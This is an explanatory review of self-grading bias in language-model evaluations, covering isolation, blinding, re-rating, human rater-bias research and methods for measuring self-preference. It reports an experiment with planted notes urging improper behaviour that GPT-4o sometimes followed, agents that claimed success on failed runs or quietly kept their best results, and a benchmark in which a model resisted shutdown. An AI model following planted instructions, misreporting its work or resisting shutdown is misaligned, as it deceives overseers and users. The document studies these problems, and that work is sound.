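# Self-grading bias in model evaluations, and how isolation, blinding and re-rating limit it

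## What self-grading is and where bias can enter

Self-grading means using a language model to score work that the same model produced, whether in the original conversation or in a new one. The practice has spread as models have taken over more research work, including experiments on other models. The worry is *self-grading bias*, which is any tendency of a grader to rate its own work more favourably than it deserves, relative to how it rates the work of others.

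*Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that a model carried out almost entirely by itself. A person suggested to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that a model might report improper instructions more readily if its system prompt warned that its inputs could be part of a test. Claude Code designed an experiment to test this idea, ran it and evaluated the results. It sent each of 50 advisory tasks, such as investment advice and hiring decisions, to both subject models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, under four *conditions*: with the warning, with a planted note, with both and with neither. The note, supposedly from an earlier session, recommended something improper, such as subtly favouring the company's own products. The two models gave 400 replies in total.

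Claude sub-agents, separate sessions that the main agent starts for a particular job, then graded the replies. Their *rubric*, the written scoring rules, covered how clearly a reply identified the planted instruction (0 to 3), how good its report was (1 to 5), and whether the model had misbehaved by following the instruction (yes or no). GPT-4o followed the instruction in 30% of runs without the warning and 6% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed it.

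An experiment of this kind has five roles, and one model can fill all of them.

| Role | Task | Who held it in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Writes the prompts, the conditions and the rubric | Claude Code, from a person's idea |
| Runner | Sends the prompts to the subject model | Claude Code |
| Recorder | Saves the replies and keeps the record | Claude Code |
| Author (or author model) | Produces the output or behaviour that the grader scores | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o |
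| Grader | Scores or classifies the output | Claude sub-agents |

For the 200 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the author and grader came from the same model family, which the post lists among its limitations. A less obvious overlap is that Claude sub-agents judged the success of an experiment Claude had designed. The two overlaps could bias different findings. If the graders favoured Claude's replies, the comparison with GPT-4o would be distorted, but Claude's scores would tend to rise both with and without the warning. Grading that favoured the hypothesis would distort the measured effect of the warning itself. With 50 replies per model in each condition, each verdict changes a rate by two percentage points. The share of Claude replies that clearly identified the planted instruction rose from 90% to 100% with the warning, a difference of five replies, so generous grading of five borderline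 cases would be enough to create the effect. GPT-4o's rise from 52% to 82% is a difference of fifteen replies and is harder to explain by generous grading.

### Why researchers use models as graders

Human grading is slow. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 model replies against a reference answer. This took about 60 hours, or just under six minutes a reply, spread over a median of 30 days. At the same pace, one person could grade the 400 replies of the Claude Code experiment in a working week, but human grading is impractical for larger studies. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, in 187,200 conversations. One person would need about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work, to read each conversation once at the same pace. The study used model graders,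 which produced 1.74 million verdicts.

Models also shorten the time from question to result. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that generates and grades tests of a chosen behaviour. They used it to conceive, refine and generate four sets of tests in a few days.

Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts scored the same conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64. Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a fair argument for using models to grade at volume, but it doesn't settle whether they are biased, because a grader whose errors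 favour itself can agree with an expert as often as one whose errors are random.

### Bias, leniency, incompetence and merit

A grader may score its own work favourably for several reasons, and only some of them are bias. Suppose Claude and GPT-4o each misbehaved in 20 of 100 replies. A grader that finds only 10 cases in each set is too mild, but equally mild to both. This is *leniency*, a tendency to score everyone high, rather than self-grading bias. A Claude grader that finds 10 cases among Claude's replies and all 20 among GPT-4o's has favoured its own family. Leniency can still distort comparisons when different graders score different models. Among the eleven graders that Teja and colleagues compared, the strictest gave an average score of 0.40 and the mildest 0.72, a gap slightly wider than the one between the best and the worst author.

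Incompetence is harder to separate from bias. A grader that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will often choose its own bad answer because it is guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the grader chooses the replacement just as often, authorship does not explain its choice. This comparison eliminated most, but not all, of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

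A grader that prefers its own answer may also be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where an answer key or a test can show which answers are correct. It examined pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and classed a vote for the grader's own answer as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was not. When the largest models chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, they were right in more than 95% of cases. On the problems they got wrong, however, these models tended to back their own answer more often than weaker models did. Separating legitimate from harmful votes requires a *reference rating*, a verdict from a test, a person or an uninvolved model that serves as the standard for judging a grader. The Claude Code experiment had none, so Claude's record of never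 following the planted note may reflect bias or may be accurate.

The bias that remains after these subtractions takes two forms. *Self-preference* is favouring one's own outputs over other authors' outputs of equal quality, for example when a Claude grader passes a doubtful reply from Claude but fails an equally doubtful one from GPT-4o. *Self-attribution bias* is rating the same reply more favourably when the conversation presents it as the grader's own than when it comes from another source. Since the text does not change, neither its quality nor its style can explain the difference.

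Self-grading does not always produce biased grades. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own short answers and GPT-4o's, and its agreement with human annotators was about the same for both sets. The questions came with reference answers, which leave little room for subjective judgment.

### Four routes and the control for each

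Bias can enter when a model grades its output in the same conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches and other actions in the same response that produced the patch, in a follow-up turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. Ratings tended to be more favourable when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, so the effect comes more from the structure of the conversation than from that information. *Isolation* limits this bias by grading the output in a new context that contains none of the original conversation. UT Austin's course slides on coding agents, *Orchestration patterns*, describe a simple way to do this. The user saves the code change to a file and starts a new session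 that reads only that file, instead of asking the original agent whether it missed anything.

The sub-agents in the Claude Code experiment were not the sessions that had written the replies, so the design was sound in that respect. But the researcher had given them the experimental design and the hypothesis, and starting a new context can't prevent bias from information the researcher adds to it.

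A file name, a heading or a recognisable prose style may reveal to a grader whose work it is grading or which condition produced it. *Blinding* means withholding from the grader who wrote the work, which condition applied or what result is expected. It was an established control in research on people and animals long before language models. The Claude Code post states that its graders were not blind. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal witnesses, also states that its graders were not blind, since every grading prompt included the name of the test. It candidly describes its scores as rubric-based measurements rather than blinded classification.

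Writing style is harder to remove from an output than labels are, and it can reveal who wrote it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, hid the authors' names but warned that their style stayed visible. This matters because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference on outputs that the grader identified as its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding names removed only about eight percent of the bias. Style can also reveal the experimental condition. About 10 of Claude's 50 replies in the plain condition described impulses in the first person ("I notice a pull toward..."), compared with all 50 when both the warning and the planted note were present, so a grader without labels could have guessed the condition from a sentence or two.

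**Errors that author and grader share.** GPT-4o never questioned whether the planted note was genuine, in any condition. As a grader, it might well accept the note too and see nothing wrong with a reply that did so, even in a fresh context with every name removed. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) calls this problem circularity. When a model writes a survey response meant to express a 4 out of 5 and then rates it as a 4, the match may show only that the model used the same boundary between 3 and 4 both times.

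The control for self-grading bias is an independent second grader, preferably a person or a model from another family. A model from the same family is a poor choice because it may favour its sibling. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other graders ranked it fourth. The design could not separate favouritism from an honest difference of opinion.

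*Re-rating* is a second grading of some or all items by a grader who has not seen the first verdicts. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of financial queries, Claude classified every answer in one experiment and a person re-rated 50 of them blind. The two agreed on 43, for a kappa of 0.81. Re-rating 50 items from the Claude Code experiment, at six minutes each, would have taken five hours. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a study of cheating among AI agents, used graders from two vendors, hid from them which model had written each text, and had a person re-rate a random fifth of the items without knowing the model, the condition or the earlier verdicts.

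**Control over the record.** Every control so far assumes that the grader receives what the author actually produced. If the runner drops awkward replies, repeats a run until the outcome is favorable, or saves a summary in place of the reply, even a blind and independent grader will judge the wrong material. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test of ten models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts a subtler case, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all.

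The solution is to keep raw logs (complete, unedited copies of every request and reply) where the model cannot alter or delete them. Instructions and scores need the same protection. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well models and human experts choose experiments, a separate agent runs the experiments and has no permission to change the file that holds its instructions. One model can hold several roles without much harm if the score comes from a system it cannot tamper with. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results, but a remote server supplied the score for each idea.

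### Where self-grading is ordinary practice

Coding agents are the most familiar case. Khullar and colleagues note that these agents write code and then review their own pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). Another set of slides, UT Austin's *Cross model verification*, gives a typical exchange in which a user reports that stored data leaks between customers. The agent edits the file, adds a test, runs the test suite and reports that the fix is correct. The added test is some evidence that the fix works, but the agent also wrote the test.

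Published evaluations also use self-grading. For the benchmark results released with Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to devise the scenarios, conduct the conversations and grade them for 16 models, including Opus 4.1 itself. In Anthropic's chart of the results, Opus 4.1 showed self-preservation, such as resistance to shutdown, in 85% of its test conversations, among the highest rates of any model. An outside grader might have found a higher or lower rate, and we can't tell which from the chart alone.

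A researcher can also end up with self-grading without choosing it. *Inspect* is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. According to its current documentation, *Model Grading*, the standard model-graded scorers use the model named in the scorer or, if there is none, the model assigned to the role "grader". If the researcher has set neither, the model under evaluation grades itself. Setting `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` makes Inspect raise an error instead, and a researcher can also name several graders that decide by majority.

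The fallback's default setup reduces the risk of bias. The grading request contains the original question, the criterion and the final answer, but not the rest of the conversation, and the standard template has no field for the author's name. A recognisable style and errors common to the author and grader can still affect the grade.

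## What research on people and animals learned about raters

Researchers compared raters and hid information from them long before language models graded their own work. Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, traces the concern about raters to astronomers' discovery of the "personal equation", a consistent difference between the times that two people record for the same star. An astronomer working alone could not notice this difference, which is still the basic reason for using a second rater.

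An observer's expectation can distort a result in two ways. It can change what the subject does, so that even a perfect record contains a false effect, or it can change only the rating. Blinding the rater prevents false ratings, but researchers have to blind whoever deals with the subject to prevent a change in behaviour.

### Expectations that change behaviour

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, answering by tapping a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes tests from 1904 that compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not. In an addition test, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum.

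| Test | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% correct (42 tests) | 8% (49 tests) |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 100% (14 tests) | 0% (12 tests) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% (31 tests) | 10% (31 tests) |

Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. It answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which it could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which it could not. The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners involuntarily leaned slightly forward after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the horse reached the right number.

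The horse's taps were real, and someone who didn't know the question would have counted the same number. Blind counting would therefore have seemed to confirm that the horse could add.

In *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to run mazes well, and led the other half to expect poor runners. In this experiment and a similar one, the students who expected bright rats obtained better learning, with significance levels of .01 and .02. Rosenthal recalls that when the researchers revealed the deception after one of the experiments, students with "dull" rats were interested to hear how the others had been fooled, but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

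The rat experiment is harder to attribute to one of the two effects, because the students both handled the animals and scored them. They may have trained the "bright" rats better or recorded their runs more generously. Rosenthal describes experimenters who obtain from their subjects the data they expect. *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024) describes the same experiment as one in which observers *estimated* lower performance. A blind scorer watching the same runs could have settled the question.

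Rosenthal found similar effects with human subjects. In three studies, 30 experimenters read identical instructions to about 375 people, who then rated photographs of faces from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Half the experimenters expected an average of +5 and half expected −5. In each study, every experimenter who expected +5 obtained a higher average than any who expected −5. However, among 36 experimenters who were paid little or nothing and were not told to bias their results, expectation accounted for only 18% of the variation in the data. Experimenters who had a stronger incentive or were explicitly told to bias their data tended to get results in the opposite direction, so people who notice pressure on their judgment may overcorrect.

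### Expectations that change only the rating

Video separates the two effects, because an observer's beliefs can't alter a recording. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) had veterinary students score the same footage of farm animals twice, slightly altering the second copy so the students would not recognise it. The researchers described the filming conditions truthfully for one copy and falsely for the other. Any consistent difference between the two scores had to come from the description.

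The students' scores shifted in all three trials. They recorded a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions among pigs supposedly selected for good social behaviour, and heavier panting in cattle when the students believed the air was 5 °C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive emotions and fewer negative ones in hens supposedly from an organic farm. The size of this last shift was related to each student's opinion of organic and conventional farming, so the label worked partly through beliefs they already held.

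Raters' expectations can bias counts as well as judgments of emotion. Keaney and colleagues showed 81 students a one-minute video of about 200 pigeons, after telling some that the birds were starving and others that they were overfed. Students who said they expected full birds counted 37% fewer pecks per minute than those who expected hungry ones, although both groups gave similar estimates of the share of the flock that was feeding. Students chose which two birds to watch, which probably explains the difference in counts. Birds that never fed made up 10% of their choices but 34% of a random sample.

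This is weaker evidence than the farm-animal trials, because 24 of the 81 students reported the opposite expectation to the one the researchers had tried to create. When the analysis compared students by the story they had received, the difference fell to 16% and was compatible with no effect. The students also reported their expectations after watching the video, so what they had counted may have influenced their answers.

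Expectations do not always change how people rate. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, raters scored duplicate clips of fish accompanied by true or false information about how long each fish had been out of the water. The false information made no detectable difference across 3,525 scores. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013) write in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* that bias is more likely when a definition is vague, the subject is hard to see, the judgment is subjective, or the observer has an interest in the answer.

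### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trials

The best human evidence on blinding comes from clinical trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

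For each trial, they divided the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The pooled result was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Suppose a blinded assessor finds 50 failures among 100 untreated patients and 40 among 100 treated ones, an odds ratio of 0.67. Multiplying by 0.64 gives an odds ratio of 0.43 for the unblinded assessor. If that assessor also finds 50 failures among the untreated patients, they have reported about 30 among the treated ones instead of 40.

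Unblinded assessors were both lenient and biased. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups, where they had no new treatment to favour, and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. Leniency alone cannot explain the larger gap in the treatment groups.

The two assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between their estimates. A fairly high agreement rate therefore doesn't rule out substantial bias.

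The ratios in individual trials varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4, and every trial had at least one feature, such as a delay between the two assessments, that might explain part of the difference. The bias looked larger for clearly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), but the data were too sparse to confirm the trend. None of the trials used a clearly objective outcome such as death.

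Two later analyses by the same group extended the finding to other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective rating scales by 0.23 standard deviations, and that the ratio of unblinded to blinded estimates for the time until an event was 0.73. The same review reports practically no difference, a pooled ratio of 1.01, between trials that blinded their assessors and different trials that did not. Those comparisons mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, found signs of exaggeration in comparisons between trials, but rated that evidence as low certainty and the evidence from within trials as moderate. Comparing two assessors' judgments of the same patients is a fairer test,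 and its results favour blinding, leaving aside how much they vary across trials.

### How often researchers use these controls

Textbooks on animal behaviour have recommended both blind scoring and independent second observers since the 1970s, but few researchers reported following the advice. *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (Burghardt et al., 2012) reviewed several hundred articles published in five leading journals between 1970 and 2010 and found that fewer than 10% reported either control. *Research Methods for the Analysis of Visual Emotion Cues in Animals* reports that only 6.3% of the animal studies had any blind component, compared with 47.5% in *Infancy*, a journal about human babies.

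Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) text-mined the life-science literature for *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* and also found that blinding was uncommon. Keaney and colleagues used their survey, Burghardt's and a 2015 survey by Kardish and colleagues to estimate that less than 15% of empirical papers report blind recording. Holman and colleagues also found that unblinded experiments reported larger effects, 27% larger in their evolutionary biology sample. This again compares different studies, and researchers who blind their observers may be more careful in other ways.

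Reporting has improved since. In 2015 the journal *Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology* began requiring authors to report their use of blinding. Its editors, Traniello and Bakker, explain the requirement in *Minimizing observer bias in behavioral research* (2015). Freeberg, Benson and Burghardt returned to the 2012 survey in *Minimizing observer bias in animal behavior studies revisited* (2024) and found progress, but concluded that the field still needed to improve a great deal.

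In *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016) surveyed researchers at a conference on animal behaviour, receiving 39 responses before a workshop on the subject and 51 after it. Respondents thought that preventing expectation bias in their next study was very important but much less feasible. They also believed that the bias had affected their own results less than those of similar studies by their peers.

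### How blinding and second raters fail

Blinding fails if the hidden information reaches the rater, or the subject, by another route. When Pfungst asked Clever Hans on which weekday certain dates fell, the horse got 4 of 14 right, but its keeper, who knew the answers, turned out to be standing nearby. Von Osten's first set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. It answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as blind tests, which would have suggested that the horse needed no visual cue.

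Human assessors also pick up clues about which group a participant is in. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which LeLaurin and colleagues asked the assessors to guess each participant's group, and the guesses were significantly associated with the true allocation. Participants may have revealed their group in conversation. Asking raters to guess is an easy check on blinding, but a correct guess does not always mean that the allocation was leaked, since an assessor who sees a patient recover may infer the treatment from the recovery.

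A second rater may not catch the first rater's bias when both have the same expectations. *Exploring the Use of a Qualitative Behavioural Assessment Approach* reports that students scoring images of rodeo calves agreed with each other more than experienced cattle practitioners did, and suggests their similar education as a possible explanation. Their closer agreement does not show that they were more accurate. In the hen study, two veterinary students who both believed that a hen came from an organic farm could have agreed perfectly on a score that was too high. Raters who learned the rubric from the same person may also have learned that person's idea of a typical result.

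People who rate the same material twice may repeat scores they remember. This may have happened in *Intra- and Inter-Observer Reliability of Qualitative Behaviour Assessments of Housed Sheep*, where observers scored the same videos a week apart. Waiting longer would reduce this risk, but observers' understanding of the definitions can change in the meantime.

### What carries over to models

A saved reply is as fixed as a video recording, so a model that grades it afterwards can distort only the rating. Evaluations where one model converses with another are closer to the case of Clever Hans. If Claude Opus 4.1's follow-up questions in the Bloom benchmark steered the tested model towards the behaviour being measured, a second, blinded grader would see that behaviour in the transcript and score it as genuine. The remedy is to fix the questions in advance or keep the hypothesis from the questioner.

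Some of these controls are easier to apply to models. A grader in a new context has no memory of its first verdict, and its definitions can't drift between sittings if the researcher keeps the model version, settings and rubric the same. The duplicate-video experiment is also simpler with a model, because a researcher can submit the same reply twice, once with the true condition label and once with a false one, without disguising the second copy.

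A copy of a model, however, has the same training and weights as the original, so the two are far more alike than two students of one teacher. Comparing their grades is like having one person grade the same work twice. It shows how consistently the model grades, but does not reveal errors the model makes every time.

The size of the human effect does not carry over to models either. The 36% exaggeration comes from clinicians judging patients, so nobody can use it to correct a model's scores. The triggers may also differ. A sentence about a farm shifted the veterinary students' scores, but telling models that they had written a patch made little difference in the tests by Khullar and colleagues.

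## Measuring whether a grader favours its own work

Researchers have to measure each model grader's bias directly, preferably on the kind of work it will grade. The simplest measure is the average score a grader gives its own work minus the average score it gives everyone else's. This *naive gap* doesn't separate bias from real differences in quality.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer the same questions and then grade all three sets of answers out of 10.

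| Grader | A's work | B's work | C's work | Naive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9 | 7 | 5 | +3.9 |
| B | 8 | 6.9 | 4 | +0.9 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3.9 | −2.1 |

In this example A's work deserves 8, B's 6 and C's 4. A is generous and adds a point to every score it gives, C is strict and subtracts a point, and B does neither. Each then adds 0.9 to the score for its own work. All three favour their own work equally, but the naive gap makes A look extremely biased and C look unfairly hard on itself, because A does the best work and C the worst.

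Reading down a column instead of across a row compares grades for the same work. A gives its own work 9.9, while B and C give it 7.5 on average, a gap of 2.4. The same comparison gives −0.6 for C. These gaps don't measure self-preference alone, because A's general leniency raises its gap and C's general strictness lowers its gap.

Average scores from real evaluations can also be misleading. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade each other's answers to 596 prompts. Going by average scores, Claude v2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both appeared to favour their own answers. Once the analysis accounted for human ratings of the answers' quality, GPT-3.5 Turbo still showed a bias, but Claude v2 showed almost none.

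### Removing quality and leniency from a table of scores

If several models have graded each other's work, a researcher can remove both confounds without any outside standard. For each cell of the table:

residual = score − grader's average − author's average + overall average

Subtracting the grader's average removes leniency, and subtracting the author's average removes quality. Together these steps subtract the overall average twice, so the calculation adds it back once. For A's score of its own work, the residual is 9.9 − 7.3 − 8.3 + 6.3 = 0.6. The residual is also 0.6 for the other two self-graded cells and −0.3 for the remaining six. The difference of 0.9 equals the bonus that each grader added.

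The residual of 0.6 is smaller than the bonus because the bonus also raised the averages. This effect shrinks as more models are included. If every model gives itself the same bonus, the residual is two thirds of that bonus with three models and ten elevenths with eleven.

Teja and colleagues applied this method to 158,400 conversations about images, with eleven models each grading all of them. Every model favoured itself. The average residual was 2.6 points out of 100, equivalent to a bonus of about 2.9. If the sign of each residual were a coin toss, all eleven would be positive about once in 2,000 attempts. The bias appeared even though the graders had been given the correct answers.

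The bias varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest and weakest model, gained 12.9 points from grading itself, while Ministral-3-8B gained 0.5. Ministral was the next weakest on questions that showed the whole image, where the majority vote of all eleven graders gave it 46.3% and Qwen 40.8%. Qwen's gain is more than twice that 5.5-point gap, so a leaderboard on which each model graded itself could easily put them in the wrong order.

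When models differ in bias, part of the bonus one model gives itself appears in the other models' residuals. Suppose A adds 0.9 to its own work, while B and C are fair. A's residual is then 0.4, and B and C each have a residual of 0.1 despite being fair. In the eleven-model study, this effect would be about 0.26 points, half of Ministral's residual, so the evidence that Ministral favours itself is weak.

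A researcher can avoid the leakage by predicting each self-graded score from the other cells. In the original example, C gives A's work two points more than B's. A gives B's work 7, so if A is unbiased it should give its own work 9, but it gives 9.9. This calculation needs at least three graders, because with two a researcher can estimate only the sum of their biases. If GPT-4o had also graded all 400 replies in the Claude Code experiment, a disagreement might have shown that at least one of the two graders favoured itself, but not which one.

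The method also assumes that a score is the sum of quality and leniency, which fails when scores cluster near the top of the scale. A more serious limitation is that it treats any unusual score a grader gives its own work as bias. A model that writes briefly and scores brief answers higher will get a positive residual for its own work, even if it rewards everyone's brevity equally. The table also doesn't show whether the graders are right, so Teja and colleagues had two people label 400 of the conversations. The majority vote of the eleven graders matched the human verdict on 96.0% of them, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader.

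### Comparing the grader with a reference rating

The most direct way to use a reference rating is to compare verdicts. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), using verdicts from uninvolved models, which they call gold judgments:

bias = share of pairs where the grader chooses its own answer − share where the gold judges prefer that answer

A grader that chooses its own answer in 60 of 100 pairs, when the gold judges prefer it in 45, has a bias of 15 percentage points. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the method, the gold verdict was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Agreement between each pair of these judges, measured by kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.68, so the gold verdict was somewhat uncertain.

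This measure allows for the quality of a model's answers, but it can show bias when a grader is only guessing. Suppose a grader tosses a coin for every pair, favouring no one, and so chooses its own answers 50% of the time. If the gold judges prefer those answers 20% of the time, the grader's measured bias is +30 points. If they prefer them 80% of the time, it is −30.

**Regression on human scores.** Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate leniency, accuracy and self-preference together. In simplified form, their equation is:

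grader's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × own

*Own* is 1 for the grader's own work and 0 for everyone else's. *a* is the grader's leniency, *b* is how strongly its scores follow the human scores, and *g* is the bonus it gives its own work. The full equation also has a term for work by models of the same family and a term for each quality scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness.

In the three-model example, suppose human raters score the work at 8, 6 and 4. C gives 7 to the work they scored 8 and 5 to the work they scored 6, so it scores one point below the humans. It should therefore give its own work, which they scored 4, a 3. It gives 3.9, so *g* is 0.9. The same calculation recovers 0.9 for A and B.

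For the real data, three trained annotators scored each of 5,364 answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings could explain, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower.

The result depends on how accurate the human scores are. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters), averaged only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that such measures come out low when most scores are high, and that all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. Random error in the human scores still makes the estimate of *b* too small, so part of any real difference in quality ends up in *g*. If the true value of *b* is 1 but the estimate is 0.5, a model whose work is really 0.2 points better than the others' will appear to have a bias of 0.1.

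**Failures that the grader passes.** Many evaluations use a rubric of yes-or-no items, such as whether a program passes a certain test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures how often a grader passes work that really failed:

overestimation rate = failed items the grader marks as passed ÷ all failed items

Self-preference is measured as the rate at which a grader passes its own failed work, divided by its average rate for failed work from other model families. If a grader passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of those by unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5. A grader that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1.

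On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where running the code shows whether each answer is correct, eight of twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20 (95% confidence interval 17 to 25), although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A high ratio can therefore come from rare errors. Increases from 0.2% to 4% and from 2% to 40% both give a ratio of 20, but the second would damage a study far more. Researchers should report both rates as well as their ratio.

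The measure counts only undeserved passes, so it also misses bias from a grader failing other authors' good work. The choice of measure can reverse the result. The same study examined HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 rubric items, using the majority vote of five models as its reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, which suggests no bias towards itself. But it gave itself a bonus of 1.5 points out of 100 in a second analysis, which compared each grader's total scores with the reference and subtracted the grader's average leniency. Gemma 3 27B showed the reverse, with a ratio of 1.10 but a penalty of 1.1 points. GPT-5 favoured itself on both measures, with a ratio of 1.54 and a bonus of 4.6 points.

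The bias was also stronger on rubric items about communication and emergency referrals than on items about following instructions, which are easier to verify, so a grader that is fair on one part of a rubric may not be fair on another.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses only pairs of answers that are about equally good. Two uninvolved models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. The grader then compares each pair twice, in opposite orders, and its choice counts only if it picks the same answer both times.

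self-preference = share of equal pairs where the grader chooses its own answer − share where it chooses a given third-party answer over another

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19% of equal pairs against a baseline of 42%. Of the twenty models in the study, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

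Yang and colleagues also require a competence test, in which the grader must choose the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Llama 3.2 3B shows why this test is needed. It seemed perfectly neutral, since the two percentages being subtracted were both 0.7%, but only because it almost never made the same choice when the order of the answers changed.

The scores that define equal quality are not very precise. When the two scoring models rated the same answer, they differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference allowed within a pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. On pairs the researchers chose because they were hard to separate, the experts' groups matched the automatic labels 79.8% of the time.

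Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove a grader's general preference for a style, although they intend it to remove both that and order effects. At most one answer in a third-party pair can win in both orders, so answers in these pairs win at most half the time on average, whatever style the grader likes. A grader that writes long answers and prefers long answers whoever wrote them would still appear to favour itself.

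These methods do not rank models consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' work in Yang and colleagues' pairs, but on LiveCodeBench it passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. Gemma 3 27B favoured its own work by 15 percentage points in the equal pairs but showed no clear bias on LiveCodeBench. A model's published bias figure is therefore poor evidence of how it will grade a different kind of work.

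### Is self-preference an artefact?

Some researchers doubt that much of the measured self-preference is favouritism at all. One reason is that good models often deserve their own votes. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had eleven models compare their own answers with those of the same seven authors. On each of three benchmarks, better problem solvers voted for themselves more often, with correlations of about 0.8. From pairs with exactly one correct answer, the researchers calculate two rates:

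legitimate share = votes for own correct answer ÷ all votes for own answer

harmful rate = votes for own wrong answer ÷ all pairs where own answer is wrong

On the mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because the first is a percentage of the model's votes for itself and the second is a percentage of its wrong answers. Suppose a model's own answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs, and it votes for all 90 of those answers and for 8 of its 10 wrong ones. Its legitimate share is 92%, since 90 of its 98 votes for itself are right, but its harmful rate is 80%.

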